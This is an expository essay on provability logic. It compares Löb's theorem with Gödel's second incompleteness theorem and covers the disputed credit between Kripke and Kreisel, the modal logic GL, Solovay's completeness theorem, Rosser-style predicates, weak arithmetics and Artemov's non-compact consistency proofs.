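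1. Suppose that the run halts. Then Z has found a proof of N in U. But since the run halts, U also proves that it does, which is ¬N. So U is inconsistent.
2. It follows that if U is consistent, N is true.
3. U can carry out the reasoning of lines 1 and 2 itself, so U proves Con(U)→N.
4. Suppose that U proves Con(U). Then U proves N, and Z eventually finds the proof and halts.
5. Since the run halts, U proves ¬N. So U is inconsistent.

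With U = T+¬A, this supplies line 5 of the derivation, and Löb's theorem follows as before. Because Z searches the proofs of U, not T, it is easier to avoid using the wrong predicate. But the derivation still needs line 3, which connects Con(U) with ¬□A.

The proof is easy to follow for readers used to thinking about programs, and it needs no boxes, but it may not save much work. The run halts exactly when U proves N, so N is equivalent to its own unprovability in U, which makes it a Gödel sentence. Giving Z its own code replaces the diagonal lemma. Formalizing line 1 in U requires a proof in U that if the run halts, then U proves that it halts. This is closely related to D3, the most laborious of the three conditions. The argument therefore proves Löb's theorem from scratch, proving G2 along the way.

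### Who found the derivation

Löb's 1955 theorem generalises G2, but according to Isaacson, logicians did not realise this immediately. It is unclear who first noticed that the theorem follows from G2. The main candidates are Saul Kripke and Georg Kreisel. Much of the evidence is recollection, some of it shared on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list in spring 2012.

The exchange began with a remark that Kreisel had apparently observed that G2 follows from Löb's theorem. Koskensilta (2012), in *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, called that direction trivial and credited Kreisel with deriving Löb's theorem from G2, using the theory T+¬A. Another subscriber pointed out that George Boolos, in a book on provability, had attributed the argument to a conversation with Kripke, "perhaps the first" to make the observation. Koskensilta replied with a source for each attribution. In *Inexhaustibility*,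 Torkel Franzén attributes a simple argument from G2 to Kreisel. In a historical chapter, Smorynski credits Kripke, who found the proof in 1967 and showed it to several people at a set theory meeting at UCLA that year. Smorynski adds that the proof became well known only in the second half of the 1970s.

Smorynski (2012) then joined the thread to say that this did not amount to taking Kripke's side. Smorynski had rediscovered the proof by accident at a conference in Kiel in about 1974 and had asked around. Dana Scott said that Kreisel had found it a couple of decades earlier, which would put it close to Löb's paper. But when Smorynski wrote to Kreisel, Kreisel denied ever having seen it. Scott may have meant Kripke. Kripke, who was upset that Smorynski doubted the credit Boolos had given, supplied the date of 1967. Smorynski knew of no earlier discovery but took an "agnostic stand", since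 someone could have found the argument in the 1950s, perhaps even Kreisel, who might later have forgotten it.

The following day, Heck (2012) added that many years before, over lunch at a restaurant in Harvard Square, Boolos had pointed to a nearby table and said that Kripke had explained the argument there in 1966. Boolos thought that this conversation had largely started his interest in provability logic. Kripke's own date is a year later, but memories can easily differ by a year, and both accounts agree that he had the proof by 1967. Scott's report and Franzén's attribution support crediting Kreisel, but Kreisel himself denied it. Kripke's claim seems better supported, though this doesn't rule out an earlier discovery.

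Kreisel did publish a proof of Löb's theorem, in a 1974 paper with Takeuti. Halbach and Visser, following Smorynski, note that one of the formulas in Kreisel's 1953 reply to Henkin foreshadowed it. This may have contributed to the confusion, since readers could easily take "Kreisel's proof of Löb's theorem" to mean the argument from G2.

Credit for the easy direction, that Löb's theorem implies G2, is less disputed. Boolos cited a 1965 survey by Kreisel for it, and G. F. Kent's review of Löb's paper credited a paper by Kreisel and Azriel Levy on reflection principles. Smorynski likewise recalled that Kreisel had often stated this implication. Koskensilta suggested that it may have been less obvious before provability logic made it routine to treat □⊥→⊥ as an instance of □A→A.

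## Stating exactly what is equivalent to what

To derive Löb's theorem for a sentence A, we applied G2 to the theory T+¬A. This theory depends on A, so proving Löb's theorem for T in this way uses G2 for many theories. Smorynski stated in the mailing-list thread about who found the argument that Löb's theorem for T is equivalent to G2 for all finite extensions of T.

A finite extension of T adds finitely many sentences as axioms. We can join these with "and" into one sentence B, so every finite extension has the form T+B. This includes T itself, since adding a tautology doesn't change what T proves. With relativised provability, the consistency sentence for T+B is ¬□(B→⊥), which T proves equivalent to ¬□¬B.

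### From Löb's theorem to every finite extension

We have derived Löb's theorem for T from G2 for finite extensions of T. For the converse, suppose that T+B proves its own consistency.

1. T+B proves ¬□¬B.
2. T therefore proves B→¬□¬B.
3. By contraposition, T proves □¬B→¬B.
4. By Löb's theorem for T, T proves ¬B.
5. So T+B is inconsistent.

This is G2 for T+B. T proves □A→A exactly when T+¬A proves its own consistency, and T proves A exactly when T+¬A is inconsistent. So Löb's theorem for a single sentence A restates G2 for the theory T+¬A. That theory is T itself when A is ⊥, and T plus the negation of Goldbach's conjecture when A is the conjecture. The translation uses D1, D2 and classical logic, but neither D3 nor the diagonal lemma.

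G2 for infinite extensions of T follows from G2 for finite ones. Suppose U adds an infinite, computable list of axioms to T, and U proves Con(U). The proof uses only finitely many of the added axioms. Let B be their conjunction, so that T+B proves Con(U). T proves that these axioms are on the list, and therefore that if T+B is inconsistent, so is U. T+B therefore proves its own consistency. By G2, T+B is inconsistent, and so is U.

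### Why G2 for T alone is not enough

None of the theories of arithmetic we are considering can be a counterexample to the claim that G2 for T alone implies Löb's theorem for T, because both theorems hold for all of them. To look for a counterexample, we need a setting where the derivability conditions hold but the diagonal lemma may not.

In modal logic, a model consists of some "worlds", a relation that determines which worlds are accessible from each world, and a truth value for each sentence letter at each world. The connectives work as usual within a world. □A is true at a world if A is true at every world accessible from it. If no worlds are accessible from a world, □A is true there for every A, including ⊥.

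Our model has two worlds, r and d. Both worlds are accessible from r, and neither is accessible from d. The letter p is false at r and true at d.

| Sentence | At r | At d | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | false | true | r sees a world, and ⊥ is false at every world; d sees none |
| ¬□⊥ | true | false | negation of the line above |
| □¬□⊥ | false | true | r sees d, where ¬□⊥ is false; d sees nothing |
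| □¬□⊥→□⊥ | true | true | the antecedent is false at r; the consequent is true at d |
| p | false | true | by our choice |
| □p | false | true | r sees itself, where p is false; d sees nothing |
| □p→p | true | true | the antecedent is false at r; the consequent is true at d |

Let the "theorems" be the sentences true at both worlds. D1 holds because if A is true at both worlds, so is □A. D2 holds because if A→B and A are true at every world reachable from a given world, so is B. D3 holds because any world reachable in two steps is also reachable in one.

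G2 also holds, because the theorems are consistent and don't include ¬□⊥, which is false at d. Even the formalised version of G2, □¬□⊥→□⊥, is a theorem. But Löb's theorem fails, because □p→p is a theorem and p is not.

Since the two theorems match up case by case, G2 must fail for some finite extension, and it fails for the one that adds ¬p. This extension proves its own consistency because ¬p→¬□p is true at both worlds, and it is consistent because ¬p is true at r. Henkin's question also has the "wrong" answer in this model. Since p has the same truth value as □p at each world, p is equivalent to its own provability without being provable.

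This is an illustration in modal logic, not a model of PA, where the diagonal lemma rules out such cases. The model has a Gödel sentence, since ¬□⊥ is equivalent to its own unprovability at both worlds. But the lemma fails because no sentence G is equivalent to □G→p. Such a G would be true at d, because p is true there, so □G would be true at r exactly when G is true at r. But p is false at r, so G would be true at r exactly when □G is false there, which is a contradiction. So one self-referential sentence is enough for G2 for T, whereas the direct proof of Löb's theorem needs a different one for each A.

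### The formalised theorems

So far we have compared two claims about T, made in English. T can also express and prove both of them. G2 for T becomes Con(T)→¬□Con(T), or by contraposition □¬□⊥→□⊥, the sentence in the table. To get G2 for T+B, we replace each □ with □_B. Simplifying B→⊥ to ¬B then gives

□(B→¬□¬B)→□¬B.

In words, if T+B proves its own consistency, then T refutes B. Now put ¬A for B:

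1. □(¬A→¬□¬¬A)→□¬¬A. This is the substitution.
2. □(¬A→¬□A)→□A. D1 and D2 let us remove the double negations inside the boxes.
3. □(□A→A)→□A. This replaces the conditional inside the first box with its contrapositive.

Line 3 is Löb's axiom, the formalised version of Löb's theorem. Each step is reversible, so the formalised theorems correspond in the same way as the informal ones. Salehi (2017), in *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*, goes in the other direction, first proving Löb's axiom and then obtaining formalised G2 for T+¬A by contraposition. Setting A = ⊥ gives only G2 for T.

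A third version uses ◇B as an abbreviation for ¬□¬B, the sentence expressing that T+B is consistent. Lutz and Walsh (2019), in *Incompleteness and Jump Hierarchies*, write formalised G2 as

◇B→◇(B∧¬◇B).

In words, if T+B is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom that T+B is inconsistent. The simplest case is the one we met earlier, PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Lutz and Walsh point out that this principle and Löb's axiom are equivalent only as schemas, that is, all the instances of one together imply all the instances of the other. The two instances for a single sentence can differ greatly. For example, when B is ⊥, the principle is trivial because ◇⊥ is refutable, but Löb's axiom is the formalised G2 for T.

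We can show that T proves Löb's axiom by using the self-referential sentence G from the direct proof. T proves both G↔(□A→A) and □G↔□A. Since T proves the first equivalence, it also proves □G↔□(□A→A). T therefore proves □(□A→A)↔□A, and the left-to-right direction is Löb's axiom.

We can also go back and forth between the theorem and the axiom. If T proves □A→A, then by D1 it proves □(□A→A). The axiom gives □A, and A follows. In the other direction, let C be the instance of the axiom for A, that is, the sentence □(□A→A)→□A. We show that T proves □C→C, and then apply Löb's theorem to C:

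1. By D2, T proves □C→(□□(□A→A)→□□A).
2. By D3, T proves □(□A→A)→□□(□A→A).
3. By D2, T proves □(□A→A)→(□□A→□A).
4. Together these give □C→(□(□A→A)→□A), which is □C→C.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves C.

This step needs D3 and applies Löb's theorem to C, not to A. In their machine-checked work, Saitou and Noguchi state the theorem and its formalised version separately, partly because they involve provability in different theories. The theorem is about what T proves, while the formalised version is already provable in the weak fragment IΣ₁, however strong T is.

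### The logic GL

GL, named after Gödel and Löb, is the modal logic that results from taking Löb's axiom as basic. Its formulas contain sentence letters, ⊥, the ordinary connectives and □, but no numbers or quantifiers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, its axioms are the tautologies, D2 in the form □(A→B)→(□A→□B), and Löb's axiom. Its two rules allow us to infer B from A→B and A, and □A from A. The second rule corresponds to D1. According to the same entry, the modal form of Löb's axiom first appeared in 1963, in a paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics that did not consider arithmetic.

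D3 is missing from the list because GL proves it. Let C now be A∧□A.

1. C implies A, so □C implies □A.
2. If we have A and □C, we therefore have both A and □A, which is C. So GL proves A→(□C→C).
3. Boxing this gives □A→□(□C→C).
4. Löb's axiom for C gives □(□C→C)→□C.
5. C also implies □A, so □C implies □□A.
6. Together these give □A→□□A, which is D3.

This makes D3 redundant as an axiom of GL, but in arithmetic we still have to prove it separately. We used D3 to show that T proves Löb's axiom, so deriving D3 from that axiom would be circular.

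The axiom holds in every model built on a given arrangement of worlds exactly when two conditions are met. The relation must be transitive (if one world sees a second and the second sees a third, the first sees the third), and there must be no endless chain in which each world sees the next. Our two-world model violates the second condition because r sees itself, so r, r, r and so on is an endless chain.

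Lutz and Walsh compare the two forms of the principle to the least element principle and induction in arithmetic. Their version of G2 corresponds to the least element principle, that every non-empty set of numbers has a smallest member. It states that if B is true at some visible world, then B is true at some visible world from which no world where B is true is visible. Löb's axiom corresponds to induction. It states that if A is true at each visible world whenever it is true at all the worlds visible from that one, then A is true at every visible world.

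### Modal fixed points

In the two-world model, Löb's theorem failed because a self-referential sentence was missing. GL has such sentences in the form of fixed points. A fixed point of a formula F(p) is a formula D without the letter p for which GL proves D↔F(D). In 1975 de Jongh and Sambin independently proved that F(p) has a fixed point whenever every p in it is inside a box. The fixed point contains only letters from F(p) and is unique up to provable equivalence.

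| Formula F(p) | Fixed point | Arithmetical reading |
|---|---|---|
| ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | the Gödel sentence is equivalent to Con(T) |
| □p | ⊤ (any tautology) | every Henkin sentence is provable |
| □p→q | □q→q | the sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem is an instance of the soundness schema |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that self-reference is "not really necessary", in the sense that an explicit formula can always replace a self-referential one. This applies to formulas built from □ and the connectives. The diagonal lemma covers all arithmetical formulas, including the one behind Rosser's sentence, which compares the sizes of proofs and so has no counterpart in GL. We also used the diagonal lemma to prove Löb's axiom in T to begin with.

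Conversely, the earlier proof derives Löb's axiom from D1, D2, D3 and the existence of the fixed points. Given D1 and D2, then, Löb's axiom is equivalent to D3 together with the existence of modal fixed points. This equivalence depends on the underlying logic. Beklemishev and Shamkanov describe a system without contraction that has D3 and fixed points, but in which a formalised version of G2 fails.

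### Solovay's theorem

We know that T proves Löb's axiom, but there might be other general principles about provability that GL lacks. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that there are none, at least in this language. To state the result, we need a way to turn modal formulas into arithmetic. A realisation assigns an arithmetical sentence to each letter, keeps the connectives and translates □ as provability in PA. Then

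GL proves A if and only if PA proves every realisation of A.

The left-to-right direction (soundness) only requires checking that PA proves the translated axioms and that its theorems are closed under the rules. The other direction (completeness) is much harder. Segerberg proved in 1971, without knowing of the link to arithmetic, that if GL does not prove A, then A is false at the root of some finite tree of worlds in which no world sees itself. Solovay used self-referential sentences to simulate this tree inside PA, which gave him a realisation of A that PA does not prove. Henk's *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL* uses Solovay's sentences to match the worlds of any finite GL model with nonstandard models of PA, where one model sees another if it contains a definition of the other and a suitable definition of truth for it.

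Solovay's theorem lets us use small diagrams to prove facts about arithmetic. If we remove the arrow from r to itself in our two-world diagram, r sees only d. Since □⊥ is true at d, □□⊥ is true at r. But □⊥ is false at r, because r sees d. So □□⊥→□⊥ fails at r, and GL does not prove it. This formula contains no letters, so it has only one realisation, and PA does not prove that realisation. We reached the same conclusion earlier from Löb's theorem and from G2 for T+Con(T).

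A formula with letters is less informative because, if GL does not prove it, PA fails to prove some realisation but may prove others. The uniform completeness theorem supplies a single realisation that turns every formula unprovable in GL into a sentence unprovable in PA, as the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *provability logic* explains.

Solovay's theorem also makes this part of arithmetic decidable. A computer can decide whether GL proves a formula by searching trees of bounded depth, though no program can do the same for the theorems of PA. Vardanyan showed in 1986 that decidability fails once quantifiers are added. A computer cannot even list the formulas with quantifiers whose realisations are all provable in PA, so these formulas have no computable axiom system.

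Solovay's theorem holds not only for PA but for every T of the kind we are considering that proves no false sentence of the form "there is an x such that F(x)", where F(x) can be checked mechanically for each number. PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent does not qualify. It proves its own □⊥, but GL does not prove □⊥. The theories that qualify all have the same provability logic, so GL can't be used to tell weak theories from strong ones. Saitou and Noguchi completed a machine-checked proof of the theorem in April 2025, to their knowledge the first.

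### Which theorem is stronger

Beklemishev and Shamkanov call Löb's theorem an "important strengthening" of G2, and Heck calls it a kind of generalisation. Both descriptions are right for a fixed T. Löb's theorem for T implies G2 for T, but the two-world model shows that the converse does not follow, even with all three derivability conditions.

Textbooks usually state G2 for all consistent theories of a certain kind, and adding an axiom to such a theory gives another theory of the same kind as long as the result is consistent. Stated this way, G2 includes every case of Löb's theorem, and neither theorem is stronger than the other. The difference is that Löb's theorem varies the sentence within a fixed theory, whereas G2 varies the theory and always uses the sentence ⊥.

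Because of this difference, a proof of G2 for one particular theory and an unusual provability formula does not by itself establish Löb's theorem for that formula. One would also have to prove G2 for every finite extension of the theory, with provability in the extension expressed by the relativised version of the same formula.

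## Checking whether a provability predicate is subject to the theorems

Both theorems hold for the ordinary formula □. But many other formulas are true of exactly the same sentences, and for some of them T does prove "consistency". Suppose we have a formula P(x) that is meant to express provability in T, and write P(A) for P applied to the code of A. To find out whether the theorems apply to P, we can ask four questions in order:

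1. Is P true of exactly the sentences that T proves?
2. Which of the conditions D1, D2 and D3 does T prove about P?
3. Which sentence built from P is supposed to express consistency?
4. Are T and its logic strong enough for the argument, and does the diagonal lemma hold?

If P satisfies all three conditions and the diagonal lemma holds, the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem works for P, and G2 follows in the form "T does not prove ¬P(⊥)". This holds even if P has nothing to do with provability. For example, Visser (2026) points out in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson* that the formula x = x satisfies the three conditions. Löb's theorem then holds trivially, because T proves P(A) for every A and so proves A whenever it proves P(A)→A. We therefore need the first question to know whether a result about P is a result about provability.

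### The Rosser predicate

The predicate used in Rosser's sentence passes the first test, but neither theorem holds for it. Let □ᴿA be the sentence "some number codes a proof of A in T, and no number up to and including it codes a proof in T of ¬A". This is true if A has a proof in T with a smaller code number than any proof of ¬A.

Since T is consistent, it never proves both A and ¬A, so the extra clause excludes nothing and □ᴿA is true exactly when □A is. D1 also holds, because if n codes a proof of A, T proves that it does and that no number up to n codes a proof of ¬A.

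Nevertheless, T proves ¬□ᴿ⊥:

1. T proves ¬⊥. Let k be the code of one such proof.
2. None of the numbers up to k codes a proof of ⊥, because T is consistent. T can check these numbers one by one, so it proves that any proof of ⊥ has a code greater than k.
3. T also proves that k codes a proof of ¬⊥.
4. So T proves that a proof of ¬⊥ comes before any proof of ⊥, which gives ¬□ᴿ⊥.

G2 therefore fails for □ᴿ, and so does Löb's theorem, since T proves □ᴿ⊥→⊥ but not ⊥. The four steps also show that T proves ¬□ᴿA for any sentence A that T refutes, not just ⊥, whereas T cannot prove ¬□A for any A.

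If D2 and D3 both held for □ᴿ, the proof of Löb's theorem would apply to it and T would be inconsistent, so at least one of them fails. D2 might fail even when proofs of A→B and A both come before any proofs of their negations. Combining them gives a proof of B, but it may come after a proof of ¬B. D3 might fail because, if □ᴿA is true, T has a proof of □ᴿA, but a proof of its negation might come earlier. Neither case arises if T is consistent, but a proof in T can't use T's consistency as a premise.

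An agent that wants to know whether T proves ⊥ would learn very little from the proof of ¬□ᴿ⊥. Even if T were inconsistent, ¬⊥ would probably still have a shorter proof than ⊥, so ¬□ᴿ⊥, which is only about which proof comes first, would still be true.

### Which condition fails

Kreisel and Takeuti asked whether Rosser predicates satisfy D2. The answer depends on the order in which the proofs are listed. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2019) reviews the results. Guaspari and Solovay found Rosser predicates that satisfy neither D2 nor D3. Bernardi and Montagna found some that satisfy D2, as did Arai, who also found others that satisfy D3.

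Kurahashi then constructed three Rosser predicates that keep as many conditions as possible. One of the additional conditions is monotonicity, a weaker version of D2: if T proves A→B, then T proves P(A)→P(B). Another is that if "for all x, F(x)" is provable, then so is each instance.

| Rosser predicate | Keeps, besides D1 | Lacks | Does T prove ¬P(⊥)? | Does T prove, for each A, that A and ¬A are not both provable? | Does T prove this for all A in one sentence? |
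|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | D2, even as one general statement | D3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | D2 for each pair of sentences; instances | D3 | yes | yes | no |
| Third | D3; monotonicity; instances | D2 | yes | no | no |

In the first construction, the list follows the usual order for as long as some assignment of truth values makes all the sentences proved so far true. Such an assignment always exists because T is consistent, so the list never departs from the usual order. T can prove for each particular number that the list has not departed by that stage, but it cannot prove this for all numbers at once, since the general statement is equivalent to Con(T). Kurahashi can therefore choose how the list would continue after a departure. It would run through all formulas, putting each formula that is true under a certain assignment before its negation, so "Rosser-provable" would then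 mean "true under that assignment". If A→B and A are true under an assignment, so is B, and this gives D2.

The second construction changes only the order of the list after the breakdown. Because T is consistent, all its Rosser predicates agree with the ordinary predicate about every real proof. Whether they satisfy D2 or D3 depends on how they are defined for the case where T is inconsistent. Stipulating a tidy list for that case gives an agent no reason to think that T is consistent.

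Feferman's predicate, from 1960, changes the list of axioms instead of the order of the proofs. It accepts an axiom only if that axiom is consistent with all the earlier ones. PA and its extensions prove that each finite collection of their own axioms is consistent, so T can confirm that each of its axioms passes this test, and the predicate is true of the same sentences as the standard one. T also proves that the accepted axioms are consistent, but the test would make any theory appear consistent, because it would discard whichever axioms caused a contradiction. According to Kurahashi, D1 and D2 hold for this predicate and D3 fails.

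### Can a second predicate support trust?

A proposal on the forum LessWrong, called relativised definitions, also uses a second predicate that is true of the same sentences as □. Its appeal is that T may be able to prove things about the second predicate that it can't prove about □. (Relativised provability, □_B, is a different notion and is true of the theorems of T+B.)

For self-trust, T would have to prove P(A)→A for every A. No predicate that satisfies D1 allows this:

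1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S for which T proves S↔¬P(S).
2. Suppose that T proves P(S)→S. Then it also proves P(S)→¬P(S), and therefore ¬P(S).
3. By line 1, T proves S.
4. By D1, T proves P(S), so T is inconsistent.

This argument doesn't use D2 or D3, so giving them up doesn't help. Giving up D1 doesn't help a sound theory either. If P is true of all the theorems, then P(S) is true by line 3, but T has proved ¬P(S). So whatever the second predicate is, T can't prove some instance of the soundness schema for it. For □ᴿ, one such instance is equivalent to Rosser's sentence, which T neither proves nor refutes.

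T may still prove P(A)→A for many sentences A, as it does for □ᴿ with every sentence it refutes. But if T does not prove A, it can't get from P(A)→A to □A→A, since it would then prove A by Löb's theorem. So T does not prove □A→P(A), even though it is true. For the Rosser predicate, assuming Con(T) is enough to derive □A→□ᴿA, since only a proof of ¬A can prevent a proof of A from counting. An agent that wanted to use □ᴿ to trust an ordinary proof would therefore need to assume Con(T), which it was trying to avoid.

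### Gödel's second theorem without Löb's theorem

The two-world model was a modal example in which G2 holds and Löb's theorem fails. There are also arithmetical examples, and we can get a simple one from Andrzej Mostowski's formula "there is a proof of x that is not a proof of ⊥". Since T has no proofs of ⊥, the formula is true of exactly T's theorems, but T trivially proves that it does not hold of ⊥. Kurahashi notes that the formula satisfies D1 and D3, so D2 must fail.

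In Mostowski's formula both theorems fail at ⊥. Now let ⊥ be the sentence 0 = 1, and change the formula so that it excludes 0 = 2 instead:

P(x) is "x is provable in T, and x is not the sentence 0 = 2".

P is still true of exactly the theorems of T. Since ⊥ is 0 = 1 and the excluded sentence is 0 = 2, P(⊥) is equivalent to □⊥. By the ordinary G2, T does not prove ¬P(⊥), so G2 also holds for P. But Löb's theorem fails for P, because T proves ¬P(0 = 2), and therefore P(0 = 2) → 0 = 2, without proving 0 = 2.

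D1 holds because T does not prove 0 = 2. D3 holds because □ satisfies it and no sentence of the form P(A) is the excluded one. D2 fails. T proves P(⊥→0 = 2), so D2 would give P(⊥)→P(0 = 2). Since T refutes P(0 = 2), T would then prove ¬□⊥. The earlier case-by-case translation between Löb's theorem and G2 for finite extensions needed D2, so it cannot be used for this formula.

Henkin's objection to Kreisel's formula applies here too. The example is artificial, but it shows that one can't establish Löb's theorem for an unfamiliar predicate P just by checking that T does not prove ¬P(⊥).

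A provability predicate can satisfy D2 even though the formalised version of Löb's theorem fails for it. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2022) cites a predicate whose modal logic is exactly K, which is GL without Löb's axiom. K proves neither ¬□⊥ nor Löb's axiom, so T does not prove ¬P(⊥) for this predicate, and some arithmetical instance of the axiom is unprovable in T.

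### Which sentence expresses consistency

If we had chosen 0 = 2 as our standard contradiction, we would have said that G2 fails for the altered formula. For ordinary provability the choice doesn't matter, because all the usual consistency sentences are equivalent. For other predicates we have to specify which one we mean. Four versions are:

- **A particular contradiction is unprovable:** ¬P(⊥).
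- **No conflict over a given sentence:** for each A, the sentence ¬(P(A)∧P(¬A)). This is a schema, with one sentence for each A.
- **No conflict anywhere:** one sentence stating that no formula is provable together with its negation.
- **Something is unprovable:** one sentence stating that there is a formula of which P does not hold.

Hilbert and Bernays expressed consistency as "no conflict anywhere", and Gödel expressed it as "something is unprovable". Given D1, "no conflict anywhere" implies each instance of the schema, the schema implies ¬P(⊥), and ¬P(⊥) implies that something is unprovable. None of these implications can be reversed without further conditions.

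A predicate P that has D1, D3 and monotonicity but not D2 shows why. Let G be a sentence for which T proves G↔¬P(G).

1. By D3, T proves P(G)→P(P(G)).
2. T proves P(G)→¬G, so by monotonicity it proves P(P(G))→P(¬G).
3. T therefore proves that if P(G) holds, then P(¬G) holds as well.
4. So if G and ¬G are not both provable, then ¬P(G) holds, and so does G.

T does not prove G, by D1, so it can't prove that G and ¬G are not both provable. This is a version of G2 for the schema. To get a result about ¬P(⊥), we would have to combine P(G) and P(¬G) into P(⊥), which uses D2. This step is indispensable, because Kurahashi's third predicate satisfies the assumptions here and T still proves ¬P(⊥) for it. Kogure and Kurahashi also separated the two versions in modal logic by constructing two Rosser predicates. The general laws of the first are exactly those that follow from monotonicity, the rule corresponding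 to D1, and ¬□⊥. For the second, ¬(□A∧□¬A) replaces ¬□⊥.

The second and third predicates satisfy the conditions that Hilbert and Bernays used in 1939. Those conditions ensure that T does not prove "no conflict anywhere", but they allow T to prove ¬P(⊥). So for these two predicates, one form of G2 holds while Löb's theorem fails at ⊥.

Gödel's original sentence, "something is unprovable", causes the opposite problem, because it is the weakest of the four and so its unprovability is the hardest to establish. In the note on derivability conditions, Kurahashi shows that D1, D2 and D3 are not enough. To prove that Gödel's sentence implies ¬P(⊥), we would suppose P(⊥) and conclude that every formula is provable. D1 and D2 let T conclude this for each particular formula, but T must prove it for all formulas at once. Montagna's conditions are enough because they require T to prove, as general statements,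 that P holds of the consequent whenever it holds of a conditional and its antecedent, and that P holds of every formula provable in pure logic. Ordinary provability satisfies these conditions too, so Gödel's claim about it was correct.

Michael Detlefsen concluded from this kind of dependence that, to justify the claim that T cannot prove its own consistency, one has to show that T proves no sentence that can reasonably be said to express that consistency. Grabmayr (2018), in *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings*, tries to meet this demand by assuming that a formula must satisfy D1 to D3 to express provability, which Detlefsen rejected. Under this assumption, Mostowski's and Rosser's formulas don't express provability, so the sentences T proves using them don't express its consistency. Without it, we need some other reason to disqualify these formulas.

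### The coding and the logic

Even D1 to D3 are not enough without the diagonal lemma. Grabmayr considers a bad choice of code numbers, in which the sentences that T proves get even numbers and all other expressions get odd numbers. Then "x is even" is true of exactly the code numbers of theorems.

This predicate satisfies all three conditions. Every instance of D2 and D3 is true, and T proves them all because it can prove whether any particular number is even. T also proves that the code of ⊥ is odd, which is ¬P(⊥). This doesn't make T inconsistent, because the diagonal lemma fails for this numbering. No program can decide which sentences are theorems of T, so no program can compute the codes, and T has no formula for the operations on codes that the lemma needs. Grabmayr argues that an acceptable numbering must be computable, and proves that G2 holds for every acceptable one. An agent could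 not use the even-odd numbering, since it would have to know whether T proves a sentence before it could write down that sentence's code.

Whether the theorems apply also depends on the underlying logic. The proof of □G→□B uses the assumption □G twice, so it needs contraction for boxed sentences, as Beklemishev and Shamkanov found.

In Beklemishev and Shamkanov's contraction-free system, Löb's theorem and the formalised version of G2 both fail, even though all three conditions hold. The system has an unprovable Henkin sentence, and infinitely many Henkin sentences that are not equivalent to one another. The ordinary version of G2 still holds, because the system doesn't prove ¬□⊥. Beklemishev and Shamkanov believe an extended system could violate the ordinary version too, but leave this for later work.

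It is unclear whether a theory of arithmetic can avoid G2 this way. Shamkanov studied a version of PA whose logic lacks contraction in general, but contraction is admissible there for boxed sentences, so G2 still holds. The two authors know of no convincing mathematical theory that avoids G2 by having a weak logic. Such a theory would also not be an obvious choice for an agent, because the agent could no longer use a fact about provability more than once.

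### Weak theories

So far we have assumed that T contains PA. In weaker theories the derivability conditions may be unprovable, and then the usual proof of G2 doesn't work. An example is Robinson's arithmetic Q, which has no induction and cannot even prove that x+y = y+x.

In 1976 Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson used a different method to show that Q does not prove its own consistency. Their result is actually about PA⁻, a theory stronger than Q that has the basic algebraic laws of addition, multiplication and order but no induction. Visser restates it using a theory with only two sentences, ⊥ and ⊥→⊥. Its only axiom is ⊥→⊥, and its only rule derives ⊥ from ⊥ and ⊥→⊥.

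This theory is obviously consistent. Any ⊥ in a proof would need an earlier ⊥, but a finite sequence containing ⊥ must have a first one. Proving that there is a first one requires induction. Bezboruah and Shepherdson constructed a structure that satisfies the axioms of PA⁻ and contains a nonstandard "proof" of ⊥. It begins with an endless run of ⊥→⊥ and ends with a run of ⊥s with no first member. PA⁻ therefore does not prove that the tiny theory is consistent. It follows that no part of PA⁻ proves the consistency of any theory that includes the tiny one. In particular, Q does not prove its own consistency.

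Kreisel argued that such results have no philosophical significance. If a theory can't prove simple facts about proofs, its formula can hardly be said to express "x is a theorem", and the so-called consistency sentence expresses only some algebraic property. Bezboruah and Shepherdson accepted this and presented their result as a technical challenge.

Visser thinks they conceded too much. We can interpret the sentences of Q as statements about the ordinary natural numbers, and on that interpretation the consistency sentence means the same in Q as in PA. Visser compares this to asking whether a theorem of set theory can be proved without the axiom of choice. It would be silly to answer no on the grounds that the theorem means something else without the axiom. Visser also speculates that Kreisel's strictness was a reaction to his own much more permissive 1953 reply to Henkin.

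Visser's reply seems right to me about meaning, but Kreisel's standard is still useful for a different purpose, because an agent that can't prove elementary facts about proofs has little use for a formula about them.

By 1985 Pavel Pudlák had found a way to extend Gödel's own argument down to Q. He restricted attention to an initial segment of the numbers on which Q can carry out more arithmetic than it can in general. Pudlák's theorem states that a theory with a computable list of axioms is inconsistent if it can interpret Q together with the theory's own consistency sentence. Visser notes that Pudlák's argument also yields Löb's theorem for theories like Q, whereas the method of Bezboruah and Shepherdson gives only the unprovability of consistency.

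With a suitable coding, PA⁻ satisfies D1, D2 and Löb's theorem. Visser's argument for this does not require D3, and Visser conjectures that the general laws of provability in PA⁻ form a logic weaker than GL. So D1 to D3 suffice for Löb's theorem, but a predicate that lacks D3 may still be subject to it.

An agent can't avoid the second incompleteness theorem by using a theory as weak as Q. Dan Willard has constructed more restricted systems that prove their own consistency, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. An agent using one would lose much of ordinary mathematics, and the consistency proof would offer little reassurance.

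### Artemov's non-compact proofs

Sergei Artemov accepts the ordinary predicate and logic but questions what counts as a proof of consistency. PA is consistent if, for every number n, n does not code a proof of ⊥. G2 shows that PA does not prove this as a single sentence beginning with "for all x". In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) argues that mathematicians also accept another kind of proof of a claim "for every n, F(n)". One gives a procedure, called a selector, that produces a proof of F(n) for each n, and then proves in PA that the procedure always succeeds.

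Artemov calls such a proof compact if PA can prove that all the proofs the selector produces use only axioms from one finite part of PA. Elijah Gadsby observed that F has a compact proof exactly when PA proves "for all x, F(x)". G2 therefore rules out compact proofs of consistency. Artemov claims that G2 does not rule out non-compact proofs of consistency, and that PA has one.

The proof is based on Mostowski's 1952 theorem that, for each n, PA proves the consistency of its first n axioms. Each of these consistency proofs uses a definition of truth for formulas of limited complexity. No single definition covers all formulas, so the proofs need more complex instances of induction as n grows. Artemov's selector produces the proof for each n, and PA proves that the selector always works.

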